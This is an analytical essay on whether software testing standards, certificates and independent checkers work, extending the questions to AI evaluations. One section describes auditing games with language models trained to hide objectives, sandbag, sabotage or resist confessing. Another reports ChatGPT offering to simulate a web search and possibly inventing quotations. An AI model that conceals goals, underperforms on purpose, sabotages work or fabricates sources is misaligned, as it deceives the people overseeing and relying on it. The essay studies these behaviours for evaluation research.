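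At Microsoft, much of the work moved to people with another job title. Some testers gladly moved with it, and one described his first five months as a developer as "awesome" in Microsoft's *Not a tester any more*. At Google, the testing job changed more than it moved to other people. Testing has survived as an occupation in the United States, though it pays less than development. Median pay in 2025 was $104,300 a year for testers and $135,980 for developers.

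Low status may also keep people out of testing. *Myths and Facts About a Career in Software Testing* (de Souza Santos, Capretz and colleagues, 2023) combines results from surveys that asked 648 students in seven countries whether they would take a testing job. Many of those who said no thought the work was repetitive and less technical than programming. Those who said yes had often done some testing, taken a course on it or known a tester.

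The article says that far more students rejected testing than chose it in every country, but its own table contradicts this. In Canada 58 per cent said no and 9 per cent said yes, but in Malaysia 40 per cent said yes and only 8 per cent said no. In Brazil the two groups were the same size. When each country is weighted by its number of students, about 19 per cent said yes, 30 per cent said no, and half said maybe. Testing was not a popular first choice in these surveys, but many students could be persuaded to do it.

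De Souza Santos and colleagues then put similar questions to 63 people in the industry, 41 of them testers. Among the testers, 93 per cent intended to stay, though the researchers found participants through their own contacts and would have missed anyone who had already left testing in frustration. The testers liked the challenge and variety of the work. They complained mostly about how companies recognised and paid them, and much less about the testing itself.

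### What CrowdStrike's tests missed

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike's software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single fault can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got past manual and automated tests.

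In February the company had added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. A definition file allowed each detection rule to examine 21 pieces of information, but the code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because all the early rules had a wildcard in the 21st place, which matches anything, so the software never needed to read the missing item. On 19 July one of two new rules required a specific value there. The software read past the end of the list, into memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

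The automated tests consisted of 12 fixed cases that engineers had chosen to represent normal use. All 12 had the wildcard, as did the rule for the stress test. A program called the Content Validator examined each new rule before release, but it relied on the definition file and also assumed that there would be 21 inputs, so it approved the rule that caused the crash. CrowdStrike did not run the new rules through the software that would interpret them, or release them to a few customers first.

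CrowdStrike's analysis doesn't explain how the company divided work between developers and testers, so the outage cannot show which arrangement is better. Supporters of integrated testing can fairly point out that the company didn't follow two of their recommendations, which are to run every change through realistic tests and to release it in stages. Staged release would probably have limited the damage to a small group of customers.

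But the outage shows that frequent automated tests are not enough. CrowdStrike could have run its 12 cases 20 million times a day without finding the fault. The Content Validator had the same weakness as the programmer who expects "scalene" for 1, 2, 3, because the answer it treated as correct came from the source of the mistake. Somebody who counted the inputs for herself, or put a specific value in each field, would have found the fault.

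CrowdStrike drew on both views of testing in its remedies. It added automated tests with a specific value for every field, a check on the number of inputs when engineers build the software, and staged releases that customers can control. It also hired two outside firms to review the code.

### AI evaluations at every change

Companies that build products on language models now have their own version of continuous integration. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) call it evaluation-driven development. They work at Thoughtworks, whose staff wrote CruiseControl.

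Suppose a shop has a chatbot that answers questions about refunds. The team collects typical questions and writes down what an acceptable answer to each must contain. Whenever someone changes the code, the model or the prompt (the written instructions to the model), a server asks the chatbot the questions and scores its answers. If the score falls below a set level, the change is not released. The team also runs the evaluation even when it has changed nothing, because the company that supplies the model may have updated it.

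Badagi and colleagues want evaluation to be part of engineering from the start, instead of a check by a quality assurance department at the end. They also want companies to maintain shared evaluation tools so that each team doesn't build its own. The *evaluation engineers* who do this work would have much in common with Google's test specialists. They could also end up with the same low status as Microsoft's testers if managers promote people for adding features but not for testing them.

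Harry's rule for flaky tests would not work for the chatbot, because its answers vary even when nothing is wrong. Suppose it gives an acceptable answer to one question 95 per cent of the time. If the team asks that question 100 times, the number of acceptable answers will have a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 2.2.

The team might therefore count 97 good answers on Monday and 92 on Tuesday, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. It has to watch for a lasting drop in the count. If the team switched off every test that sometimes fails, it would have very few left.

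Scoring the answers is harder than running the questions. Ordinary code can check whether a reply gives the correct refund period, but not whether it would mislead a customer. People can judge that, but they can't do so every time someone changes a line of code, so many teams have a second language model grade the answers against written criteria. Badagi and colleagues recommend using ordinary code first and evaluating meaning only where necessary. Models can also write the test questions, and unit tests for conventional programs.

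It is still uncertain how far these automated evaluators can replace people. Microsoft's red-teamers still relied on human judgement in 2025, and Badagi and colleagues included human oversight in their strategy in 2026. This is advice from people who do the work, and a company that wants to rely on a grading model still needs to measure how well that model grades.

Measuring how often a grading model agrees with a skilled person can be badly misleading. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers from a medical chatbot are dangerous. A grading model that approves everything will agree with a doctor 98 per cent of the time and catch none of the 20. The company needs to know how many dangerous answers the grader catches, so it needs doctors to read a sample that includes enough of them.

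Models can also share blind spots. If a language model writes the triangle program, its tests and the criteria for grading them, it may make the same mistake in each, such as accepting side lengths of 1, 2 and 3 as a triangle. Grading with a different model may help, but less if both models were trained on much the same data.

The integrated approach suits the refund chatbot better than it suits the most powerful models. The shop can release a new version to a few customers and withdraw it if the answers get worse. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and withdrawing one from an online service does not undo a cyberattack it has helped with.

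Letting developers run every evaluation themselves creates another problem. In test-driven development, programmers are supposed to keep changing the code until it passes the tests. If developers keep training a model until it passes a dangerous-capability or safety evaluation, the model may have learned only to do well on that evaluation. Developers can still use evaluations at every change to guide their work, but they also need some they have not trained against, and it would be sensible for someone else to keep those.

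## Do written standards lead to better testing?

The four views of good testing differ on questions that researchers can partly check. A written standard can improve testing only if some methods reliably find more faults than others, and if following the standard leads people to use those methods well.

### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers usually compare testing techniques by planting known faults in small programs, assigning people to techniques at random, and counting how many of these *seeded faults* each person finds. In a well-known 1987 experiment, Victor Basili and Richard Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students use three techniques. In *functional testing*, the tester works from the specification and picks inputs by equivalence partitioning, including some at the edges of each group. In *structural testing*, she works from the code and adds inputs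 until she has run every statement. In *code reading*, she works out what each small piece of code does without running it, combines these into an account of the whole program, and compares that account with the specification.

A structural tester could run every statement in the triangle program using the inputs 3, 4, 5, then 5, 5, 5, then 3, 3, 4, and see only correct answers. She would miss the fault because it is a missing comparison, and running every statement only exercises the code that exists. A functional tester would find it if she tried the equal sides in every position, and someone reading the code carefully might notice that it compares only two of the three pairs of sides.

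*Defect Detection Efficiency* (Rashmi and Suma, 2014) summarizes Basili and Selby's findings. The professionals detected the most faults by reading code, fewer by functional testing and the fewest by structural testing. One group of students did equally well with reading and functional testing but worse with structural testing, while in another group the technique made no difference. The results also depended on the type of program. Code readers found more faults in the interfaces between parts of a program, and functional testers found more in the logic that controls what the program does next.

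Basili and Selby also asked people to estimate what share of the program's faults they had found. Code readers gave the most accurate estimates. Functional testers, who used one of the most widely taught techniques, gave the least accurate. This is a problem for a standard such as IEEE 829, under which testers finish by judging the program.

Later experiments found even less difference between functional and structural testing. In *Efectividad de técnicas de prueba de software aplicadas por sujetos novicios* (2015), Gómez, Aguilar and Ucán collected four of these experiments, by Kamsties and Lott, Roper and colleagues, and Juristo and Vegas, and added one of their own.

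| Experiment | Faults found by functional testing | Faults found by structural testing |
|---|---|---|
| Kamsties and Lott, 1994 | 51% | 52% |
| Kamsties and Lott, 1995 | 62% | 56% |
| Roper and colleagues, 1997 | 55% | 57% |
| Juristo and Vegas, 2003 | 62% | 58% |
| Gómez and colleagues, 2013 | 4.2% | 4.5% |

In the first four experiments, the two techniques never differ by more than six points, and neither is better every time. Testers missed at least 38 per cent of the faults with either technique. A standard that required one instead of the other would therefore have achieved very little. Requiring several techniques would make more sense, since Basili and Selby's results suggest that different techniques catch different kinds of fault.

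The last row comes from 31 first-year students in Mexico, whereas the earlier experiments in the table used third- and fourth-year students. The first-years had practised both techniques before each tested a program of about 250 lines containing six seeded faults. Those doing functional testing divided the inputs into groups, wrote test cases, ran them, recorded the outputs and checked them against the specification. A standard would require much the same steps. Yet the averages work out to eight students finding one fault each and 23 finding none.

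The students wrote weak test cases and also missed most of the faults that those cases exposed. With functional testing, their cases made the program give a wrong output for 21 per cent of the faults, but the students noticed only about a fifth of these, even though they had the oracle in front of them to check the output against. The comparison with the older students is loose because it runs across separate experiments, but a gap of about 50 points is hard to explain by differences in the set-up alone.

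Supporters of standards might call this an unfair test, since nobody proposes that first-year students apply a standard unaided. Feitelson (2015), in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, partly agrees. He reports that 87 per cent of software engineering experiments between 1993 and 2002 used students. He thinks this is often reasonable, because researchers mostly want to know which of two methods works better, and the answer may be the same for students and professionals. But he advises against using beginners for demanding tasks, and thinks ability matters more than whether someone has graduated.

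His review also includes evidence on who benefits from a prescribed method. In five repetitions of an experiment, a fault-finding technique that used a formal notation helped two groups of graduate students and practitioners but none of the three groups of undergraduates. In another experiment, extra notes on design diagrams helped inexperienced people more than experienced ones, who could understand the diagrams without them. Bloor Research's suggestion in 2014 that less skilled testers need standards most is therefore true of methods that supply knowledge beginners lack, but not of methods that assume they already have it.

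### Exploratory testing against written test cases

Exploratory testing, the context-driven testers' favourite method, has done better in experiments than research on the choice between functional and structural testing would suggest. *Arguing Practical Significance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Torkar, Furia and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed data that Afzal and colleagues had published in 2015. Thirty-five students and practitioners tested jEdit, a text editor for programmers, in two 90-minute sessions. Some were randomly assigned to explore the program freely, while the others had to write down test cases and expected results that someone could rerun later.

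From these data, Torkar and colleagues estimated that an exploratory tester would find 8.3 faults on average and a tester with written cases 1.4. That is nearly six times as many, although they describe the difference as roughly threefold. More than 18 per cent of the participants found no faults, and all of these were using written cases. Experience made less difference, with estimates of 5.7 faults for experienced participants and 4.0 for the rest. The article gives the number of experienced participants as 23 in one place and 12 in another, but only 12 fits its averages.

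On these figures, requiring everyone to write test cases first would have made testing worse. But Itkonen and colleagues, who ran a similar comparison in 2007, reported only that writing test cases in advance brought no benefit in finding faults. Preparation time may explain much of the difference. A tester who has to write her cases during the session has less time to run them. If she writes them beforehand, the session measures only how well she uses them, and the hours she spent writing aren't counted.

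Which way of counting is fair depends on what happens to the cases afterwards. Torkar and colleagues tried to put a price on each approach, using

value of a session = (saving per fault × faults found) − (hourly pay × hours).

They assumed that each fault found saves $150 and that testers cost about $134 an hour. After adjusting for the way people weigh risks, they valued a three-hour exploratory session at $454 and a session with written cases at $8. The formula leaves out the value of being able to rerun written cases on every new version. To match the exploratory session's value, the written cases would have to catch about three more faults later on. They might well do so in a program that changes every week, but two 90-minute sessions on one version can't show whether they would. Such short experiments also can't show whether the faults found would have troubled users, or whether a new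 employee could take over the work from the records.

A company can also use both methods, as Rashmi and Suma argue it should. They report that testers found between 151 and 622 extra faults in each of four projects at a maker of printing products after giving a tenth of their testing time to exploration. These figures are hard to believe. In one project, the testers would have had to find 622 extra faults in 13.5 person-hours, or one per tester every 78 seconds, including the time to write it down. The study also had no control group, so it adds little to the evidence from the experiments.

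### Whether companies follow the standards

There is less evidence on whether people follow testing standards than there is on testing techniques. Andersson and Runeson's 2002 survey of 11 Swedish companies, cited by Rashmi and Suma, found that large companies emphasised a documented process, while in small ones a few key people largely determined how testing was done. So a document may have less influence in a small company, where a skilled tester can do things her own way. But the documented processes may have been the companies' own, and the survey does not show how many of the 11 followed IEEE 829.

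It would be hard to count the companies that follow ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, even with a good survey, because the standard allows tailored conformance. A company that adopted most of the standard's processes and one that adopted two can both claim to follow it. For a survey to be useful, researchers would have to ask which parts each company uses, whether anyone checks that it uses them, and whether testers choose different tests as a result.

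Showing that the standard reduces failures would be harder still. If companies that conform had fewer failures in use, the standard might not be the reason, because those companies may also make more dangerous products, answer to a regulator, employ more testers and spend longer on design. A large company could test the standard's effect by introducing it in half of its teams, chosen at random, and comparing the failures that customers report for each half over the next two years. When critics of 29119 demanded evidence in 2014, its defenders did not produce a study of this kind. The experiments on techniques can't provide that evidence, because none compared people who conformed to a standard with people who didn't, and none followed a program into use.

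The main remaining argument for software testing standards is that customers need to know what testers did. Customers do need this information, but a standard can provide it without improving the tests.

### What AI evaluators have settled

AI evaluators have had much less time than software testers to find out which of their methods work, and part of their literature is still mostly proposals. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed audits of how AI systems fit together with other software, their users and their surroundings. For example, an auditor might check whether a hospital's records reach a diagnostic model in the right format, or how doctors use its recommendations. The review found 58 documents on the subject out of 4,259, and nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed or sketched a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one.

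The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches and named 33 qualities to assess, such as fairness, robustness and trust. One audit alone listed 18 of these. At most two of the documents (fewer than 5 per cent) referred to an established standard or certification. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and those that did seldom explained what qualifications an auditor should have. Some audits did not examine what they claimed to. One set out to audit systems for diagnosing skin cancer but measured only the model's accuracy on images.

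The review covers only part of AI evaluation. Davis and colleagues searched in November 2024, and general-purpose and generative systems made up less than 30 per cent of what they found. They also excluded ISO and IEEE standards from the search, so they would have missed any standard that auditors already used but researchers had not written about. Even so, the literature at the time contained no agreed method for this kind of audit.

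The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, has chosen a much smaller task. Its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers tests that someone else has already built and that a computer can score, often with another language model as the judge. It leaves out red-teaming, agents that use tools over many steps, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. Decisions about releasing a powerful model depend heavily on these omitted subjects, though AISI expects the network to turn to agents next.

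Within these limits the guidance contains some firm rules on method. One is that evaluators must not use the same questions to improve their prompts and to report the final score. Suppose an evaluator has 200 programs with known security flaws, and tries 20 prompts on all of them. Suppose also that the prompts are equally good, and that with each of them the model exploits 20 per cent of such flaws in the long run. If every attempt is independent, chance alone gives each score a standard error of

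√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points.

The best of 20 such scores will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average, so the evaluator will report roughly 25 per cent for a model whose true rate is 20 per cent. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends using two to five questions for a first look, 70 to 80 per cent for improving the prompts, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. A set of 200 flaws could be split into 3, 147 and 50.

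Keeping the questions separate removes the bias, but a final score based on 50 flaws has a standard error of 5.7 points, twice as large as before. An evaluator with few questions may reasonably choose a different split, and the network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb. The rule against reusing questions is ready for a standard because it follows from statistics, and an evaluator who disagrees with it is mistaken. The right percentages depend on the case, so a standard that required the network's would repeat what the context-driven testers disliked about 29119.

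The network also advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference, because a company that supplies access to a model may run a faulty or degraded copy. This will catch some real faults. But if an evaluator looks for mistakes mainly when her results differ from the developer's, her corrections will tend to bring them closer to the developer's scores. To avoid this, she would need to check some of the matching results just as carefully.

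### Agreement among experts

Experts have also tried to agree on good practice through *Delphi studies*. The organisers send a panel of experts a series of questionnaires. After each round, the members see a summary of everyone's answers and can revise their own. They usually don't know who gave which answer, so they are less likely to defer to a famous member.

A project called Evals-Consensus applied this method to AI evaluation in 2026. According to the February issue of the monthly newsletter *AI Evaluation Digest*, the project's organisers registered their procedure in advance and sought participants from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice. By the June issue, they had held a public consultation and published their first guidance, which recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organisations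 from several countries signed a statement in support.

The Delphi study of evaluation standards was more open than the ISO process that James Bach complained about in 2014, but it still measures only what its panel believes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), whose literature review fed into the study, warns that the review drew on highly cited work and may under-represent newer or less popular views. A panel that starts from such a review may just confirm what the field already does.

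Broad wording can also hide a dispute. An auditor and a laboratory can agree that evaluators should have "appropriate access" to a model, even if the auditor wants to see the model's internal workings and the laboratory means two weeks with an ordinary interface. Anyone deciding whether to turn such guidance into a rule needs to know how each group voted on the specific wording.

### Standards for reports come first

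AI evaluators seem to agree more readily about what to report than about how to test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, listed eight points of agreement among the network's members. Half deal largely with reports. The members agreed that evaluators should state their objectives, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The points about method are mostly general, such as checking for errors and making tests realistic. The members had not settled how to test a whole AI system, what to do first when money is short, or how flexible a template for reports should be.

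It makes sense to standardise reporting first, because experts only have to agree on what a reader needs to know, whereas standardising a method requires knowing that it works better than the alternatives. An evaluator can state whether she tested the model with its safety filters on, how many attempts she allowed and who paid her, even if nobody knows how many attempts are enough.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes reporting the circumstances of an evaluation under six headings: who the auditors are, what they covered, their methods, their access and resources, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing reports it examined omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. Similarly, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's institute, asks for enough disclosure to let readers judge an evaluation's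 quality and limits and, where feasible, let other evaluators repeat it.

Like IEEE 829, a reporting standard can't stop a careless evaluator from running poor tests. But if many evaluators record the same details, researchers can later compare them with what happened after release. They might learn whether longer red-teaming found the weaknesses that attackers later exploited, or whether evaluators with deeper access missed fewer of them. Such findings would begin to provide the evidence that the defenders of 29119 could not supply.

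Lawmakers may not want to wait that long. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out. The paper calls on researchers to establish which evaluations are valid and reliable, and how much they cost to run. It adds that where researchers don't agree on a test, as in biosecurity, telling policymakers so would also help. A standard could address this by requiring evaluators to explain which biosecurity tests they chose and why, without presenting any of them as the accepted method.

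## Do certificates identify good testers?

A customer who can't judge a test report may hope to judge the tester instead. ISTQB has issued more than a million certificates partly for that purpose, so it matters whether certified testers do better work than uncertified ones.

### How to validate a certificate

The most direct check is to give certificate holders and comparable testers without a certificate the same faulty program and the same number of hours, then count the faults each person finds. The design of the jEdit experiment, which *A Method to Assess and Argue for Practical Significance in Software Engineering* (2018) also analyses, could be reused for this. The researchers grouped people by experience as well as by how they tested. A new study could group testers by certificate instead, provided the two groups had similar experience.

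A hiring manager only needs to know whether certificate holders are better testers, not why. They could be better even if the course taught them nothing useful, because conscientious testers may be more willing to study for the exam. An employer deciding whether to pay for courses needs to know whether taking one makes people better testers. To find that out, researchers would have to choose at random who takes the course.

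Even a real difference between the groups may say little about one applicant. Suppose 40 holders find 11 of 20 faults on average and 40 non-holders find 9, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 4. The standard error of the difference is

4 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.9 faults,

so the gap of two faults is probably not luck. But if scores follow a bell curve, a holder picked at random will outscore a random non-holder only about 64 per cent of the time. The manager would do better with the certificate than with a coin, and probably better still by watching each applicant test something for an hour.

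### What testers and experts say about ISTQB

Garousi and colleagues summarized six earlier works that promoted the ISTQB scheme, discussed its syllabuses and courses, or compared it with standards such as 29119. None of the summaries mentions a comparison between the faults that certificate holders and non-holders found. In their own study, Garousi and colleagues collected opinions from the web and asked four experts how reasonable those opinions were, but didn't compare the faults that the two groups found.

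ChatGPT did much of the collecting, in a "deep research" mode that searches the web in many steps and writes up the results. The mode was unavailable at first. ChatGPT proposed to simulate the search from its "internal database", and a researcher had to switch the mode back on. Two rounds of searching produced 20 sources. ChatGPT then sorted their statements into five kinds of praise and ten kinds of criticism, and the researchers checked its work.

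The sources are an unrepresentative sample of the trade. Seven only praise the certificates, six only criticise them and seven do both. Four of the seven favourable sources come from ISTQB or its American board, and James Bach wrote three of the six critical ones. Two of the Reddit threads have the same title and year, so they may be the same thread.

At least some of the article's quotations also have the wrong source, and ChatGPT may have made some of them up. The researchers knew that ChatGPT could invent titles and web addresses, and they reported checking every quotation against its source. But the article quotes several comments from LinkedIn, and none of its 20 sources is a LinkedIn page. It also credits Michael Bolton with a remark from a post that its own source list attributes to Bach.

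The experts' ratings don't depend on the exact wording of the quotations. Two of the four experts held several ISTQB certificates and the other two held none. None of the four had a formal role in ISTQB. They rated how accurate the praise was and how fair the criticism was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Opinion | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Certification gives testers basic knowledge and a shared vocabulary | 4.75 |
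| It helps them get jobs and promotions | 4.5 |
| It makes their testing more structured and efficient | 3.0 |
| The exams put too much weight on memorising | 4.5 |
| The certificates don't properly measure testing skill | 4.25 |
| The scheme has financial motives | 3.0 |

Averages from four people are rough, but the top ratings are compatible. If employers use certificates to screen applicants, a certificate can help someone get a job without showing that she can do it.

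The exam's design supports the criticism. ISTQB labels each learning objective by the kind of thinking it requires, and many at Foundation level involve only remembering or understanding. For others, candidates apply a technique to a described situation, but they never work with a faulty program. ISTQB has endorsed another organisation's Practical Tester certificate, which aims to examine applied skill, and Garousi and colleagues suggest adding fault-finding tasks to ISTQB's own exams.

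### Why a survey of holders can't settle it

Supporters of certification can point to ASTQB's *89% of software testers more valuable to their organization after ISTQB certification*, which reports a survey of 219 certified testers. In the survey, 83 per cent also said they had become more systematic since their first certificate. The announcement is undated, but it gives the number of certified testers worldwide as 110,000, so it must be many years old.

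ASTQB surveyed only certificate holders, so its figure cannot show whether the certificate made them more valuable to their employers. A tester who passed the Foundation exam in her first year at work and answered the survey four years later would probably have become more valuable by then even without the exam. If 89 per cent of uncertified testers also said they had become more valuable over the last four years, the survey would give no sign that the certificate had helped. If only 60 per cent said so, the certificate might have helped a good deal.

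The survey also left out people who had failed the exam or decided it wasn't worth the fee. Those who passed had spent money and evenings on it, so they had some motive to think it worthwhile. Testers can also misjudge their own work, as the functional testers in Basili and Selby's experiment did.

### What good testers know

*Identifying and characterizing highly performing testers*, a master's thesis on three Finnish software companies, reports that researchers have studied good programmers more than good testers. *What Characterizes a Good Software Tester?* draws on interviews with testers and test managers in four companies, who most often named communication and a background in IT as traits of a good tester. These are opinions, and a tester who communicates well may simply get more credit for the faults she finds.

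For *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing*, Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2013) filmed testers thinking aloud as they worked, in 12 sessions at four organisations. The testers used their knowledge of the field the software served, of the system itself and of software in general to decide what to test and to judge whether the results were correct. Many of the failures they found were outside the area they were supposed to be testing.

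A payroll clerk, for instance, might notice that a tax deduction is too low while checking the layout of a payslip. A general exam can test her knowledge of software, but not her knowledge of payroll or that particular system. She might be a poor choice to test a flight simulator, so a single grade for "testing skill" could mislead employers in both fields.

Experience is only a rough guide to this kind of knowledge. In the jEdit experiment, the more experienced participants found somewhat more faults, but the researchers measured experience as years working as a software developer, which may not have included much testing.

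Counting the faults that testers report at work is an unreliable way to measure their skill. In *Who Tested My Software?*, Mäntylä, Itkonen and Iivonen found that, at the companies they studied, faults reported by developers were the most likely to be fixed and those reported by specialised testers the least likely. The specialists may have reported more trivial problems, or developers may have prioritised faults that got in their own way. People also overrated the importance of faults in their own products. An examiner can avoid most of these problems by choosing the faults herself.

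### Fault seeding as an examination

Fault seeding began as a way to estimate how many faults remain in a program. Before testing starts, someone plants a known number of faults, S. The testers, who don't know which faults are planted, find s of them and also n *native* faults, which were there already. If they find native faults at the same rate as planted ones, then n/N = s/S, where N is the total number of native faults. Therefore

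N = nS/s.

Suppose someone plants 50 faults, and the testers find 40 of them and 60 native faults. The estimated number of native faults is 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75, so about 15 native faults remain.

The estimate is too low if planted faults are easier to find than native ones. Suppose the testers catch 80 per cent of the planted faults, as before, but only half of the native ones. The 60 native faults they found then come from a total of 120, so 60 remain instead of the estimated 15. If the planted faults were less realistic and even easier to find, the estimate would be lower still, and the company would be more overconfident.

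Planted faults probably tend to be easier to find, because the person planting them uses mistakes she can think of. She might delete a comparison from the triangle program, but she is less likely to plant a gap in the specification, such as the missing rule for 1, 2, 3.

In an examination, the candidate's score is s/S, the share of planted faults found. Ranking candidates by this score requires a weaker assumption, that people who are better at finding planted faults are also better at finding native ones, even though the planted faults may all be easier. A pass mark of 80 per cent still wouldn't mean that someone who passes finds 80 per cent of native faults. The examiner also has to count false alarms, because otherwise a candidate could do well by reporting every line as faulty.

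A score from a single sitting is also imprecise. If the faults are independent and about equally hard, the standard error for a candidate who finds 40 out of 50 is about 5.7 percentage points. The exam could distinguish her from someone who finds 25, but not reliably from someone who finds 37.

### Searching AI models for planted behaviour

AI researchers have begun to test evaluators in much the same way, in exercises called *auditing games*. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its trainers scored it, and trained it to hide that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then examined the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

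Others soon varied the game. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic tested AI agents on the same model, and another agent on ten other planted behaviours. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave five models to a team of three or four people. Some of the models were *sandbagging*, or hiding what they could do. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release checks on five models, three of which would sabotage the company's work. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests.

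| Game | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Three found the objective |
| Anthropic, same model | An AI agent | Found it in 13% of runs, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Anthropic, ten behaviours | A second AI agent | Found seven |
| Taylor and colleagues | One human team | Classified one model of five correctly, then two when they could also train the models |
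| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an AI agent | Classified all five correctly within two hours |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent with various tools | Found 22% to 51% on average, depending on how the model was trained |

Treutlein's researcher was not necessarily a better auditor than Taylor's team. The saboteurs he faced made no effort to hide. Taylor's team faced opponents who had designed the models to defeat them and given the harmless ones odd habits to attract suspicion. In the first phase, the team flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were sandbagging. To compare two evaluators, an examiner would have to give them the same models, or models she already knew to be equally difficult.

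AuditBench shows how much the difficulty of finding planted behaviours can vary, even when the behaviours are the same. The agent did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and worse on those that had learned from sample conversations. Stronger training against confessing made the behaviours even harder to find. Nobody yet knows which kind of model is most like one that has picked up a bad behaviour by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones, which is an old weakness of fault seeding.

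An impressive set of tools doesn't guarantee skill either. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. Adding a tool meant to make the models more honest cut the rate to 22.3 per cent, because it often produced false confessions from the models, which the agent then pursued. With the best tool, the rate was 58 per cent. A customer comparing bids from evaluators learns little from their lists of tools unless she knows how well they use them.

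### An exam for people or for firms

A game with five models is too short to be an exam. If each model is either sound or faulty, someone who tosses a coin for each will get at least four right 19 per cent of the time. With twenty models, the chance of getting at least sixteen right, also 80 per cent, is about 0.6 per cent. But Taylor and colleagues allowed their team 240 person-hours for five models in the main game. At that rate, twenty models would take 960 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work for one person.

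Few people would sit such an exam, but a firm might. Testing a firm would also come closer to testing what the customer buys, since most evaluations combine several people's knowledge with the firm's own tools. In Treutlein's game, the AI agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher caught the other two by reading the most suspicious of about 2,100 transcripts himself. An exam that tested the researcher or the agent alone would not have measured the combination a customer would hire.

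Medical laboratories take proficiency tests in which an organiser sends them samples with contents known to the organiser. An examiner could likewise ask an AI evaluation firm to assess a model with a planted behaviour, on the firm's usual terms for time and access. Ideally, the firm would not know that the job was an exam. If it knew, it might assign its best people. The result would go out of date when the people who did the assessment left or a new generation of models arrived.

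The supply of exam questions is a harder problem. Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. AI agents can start afresh each time, so they are useful for comparing tools, though they sometimes fail in ways that a person wouldn't. The AuditBench models and their training data are public, so they are better suited to practice than to exams. An examining body would have to keep making new models in secret and check that each set was about as hard as the last.

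It would also have to decide which misses matter most. A reader commenting on Anthropic's post pointed out that the behaviours its agents missed included deliberately doing poor research and faking solutions to pass tests, which he considered among the most dangerous. An evaluator could find seven behaviours out of ten and still miss the ones a customer would most want to know about.

Even a well-made game wouldn't show whether an evaluator can question a company's managers or decide how much capability is too much. For now, a government registering AI auditors could use games like these to reject firms that miss an obvious saboteur, but it couldn't treat a pass as proof that a firm would catch a model that hides its faults well.

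## Do independent testers find more, and does it matter who pays them?

A firm that can find planted faults may still miss real ones, or leave them out of its report, if the developer chooses and pays it. Supporters of independence predict that checkers who are separate from the developer in technique, management and money will find more faults and report them more honestly. NASA has run a separate checking facility since 1993, so its experience may show whether such checkers find more.

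### What NASA gets for its money

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) typically costs 5 to 10 per cent of a project's budget, according to a conference presentation published by NASA. The presentation cites studies that put the return at two to ten times the investment. It also cites a 2008 NASA study that found returns from 1.5 to 12, but the team behind that study could not find a common method of calculating them. Even case studies that used the same method had different results.

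The return consists mostly of expensive repairs that nobody had to make later. NASA's *ROI Example* explains the arithmetic with invented numbers. Suppose a release contains 100 faults. Each costs $1,000 to fix if someone finds it in testing and $10,000 if it turns up in operation. The developers find 75. Without independent testers the other 25 turn up in operation, and the repairs cost

75 × $1,000 + 25 × $10,000 = $325,000.

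If independent testers find 15 of those 25, the repairs cost

90 × $1,000 + 10 × $10,000 = $190,000.

The testers have saved $135,000. If they charged $45,000, the return is three to one.

This result depends heavily on the tenfold difference in the cost of a repair. In *Methodology Evaluation*, Page described five years of data from NASA's Goddard centre on software for controlling satellites from the ground, where the average cost of a repair often roughly doubled from one phase of a project to the next. If a fault costs only $2,000 to fix in operation, the independent testers save $15,000, which is less than the $45,000 the customer pays them. Faults in a spacecraft already in orbit are much harder to fix than faults on the ground, so the tenfold and twofold differences may both be realistic for different projects.

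The example also assumes that nobody would do any extra testing without independent testers. A fairer comparison would be to give the developers the same $45,000 for extra testing and count how many of the 15 faults they found. If they found 12, the independent testers' advantage would be three faults.

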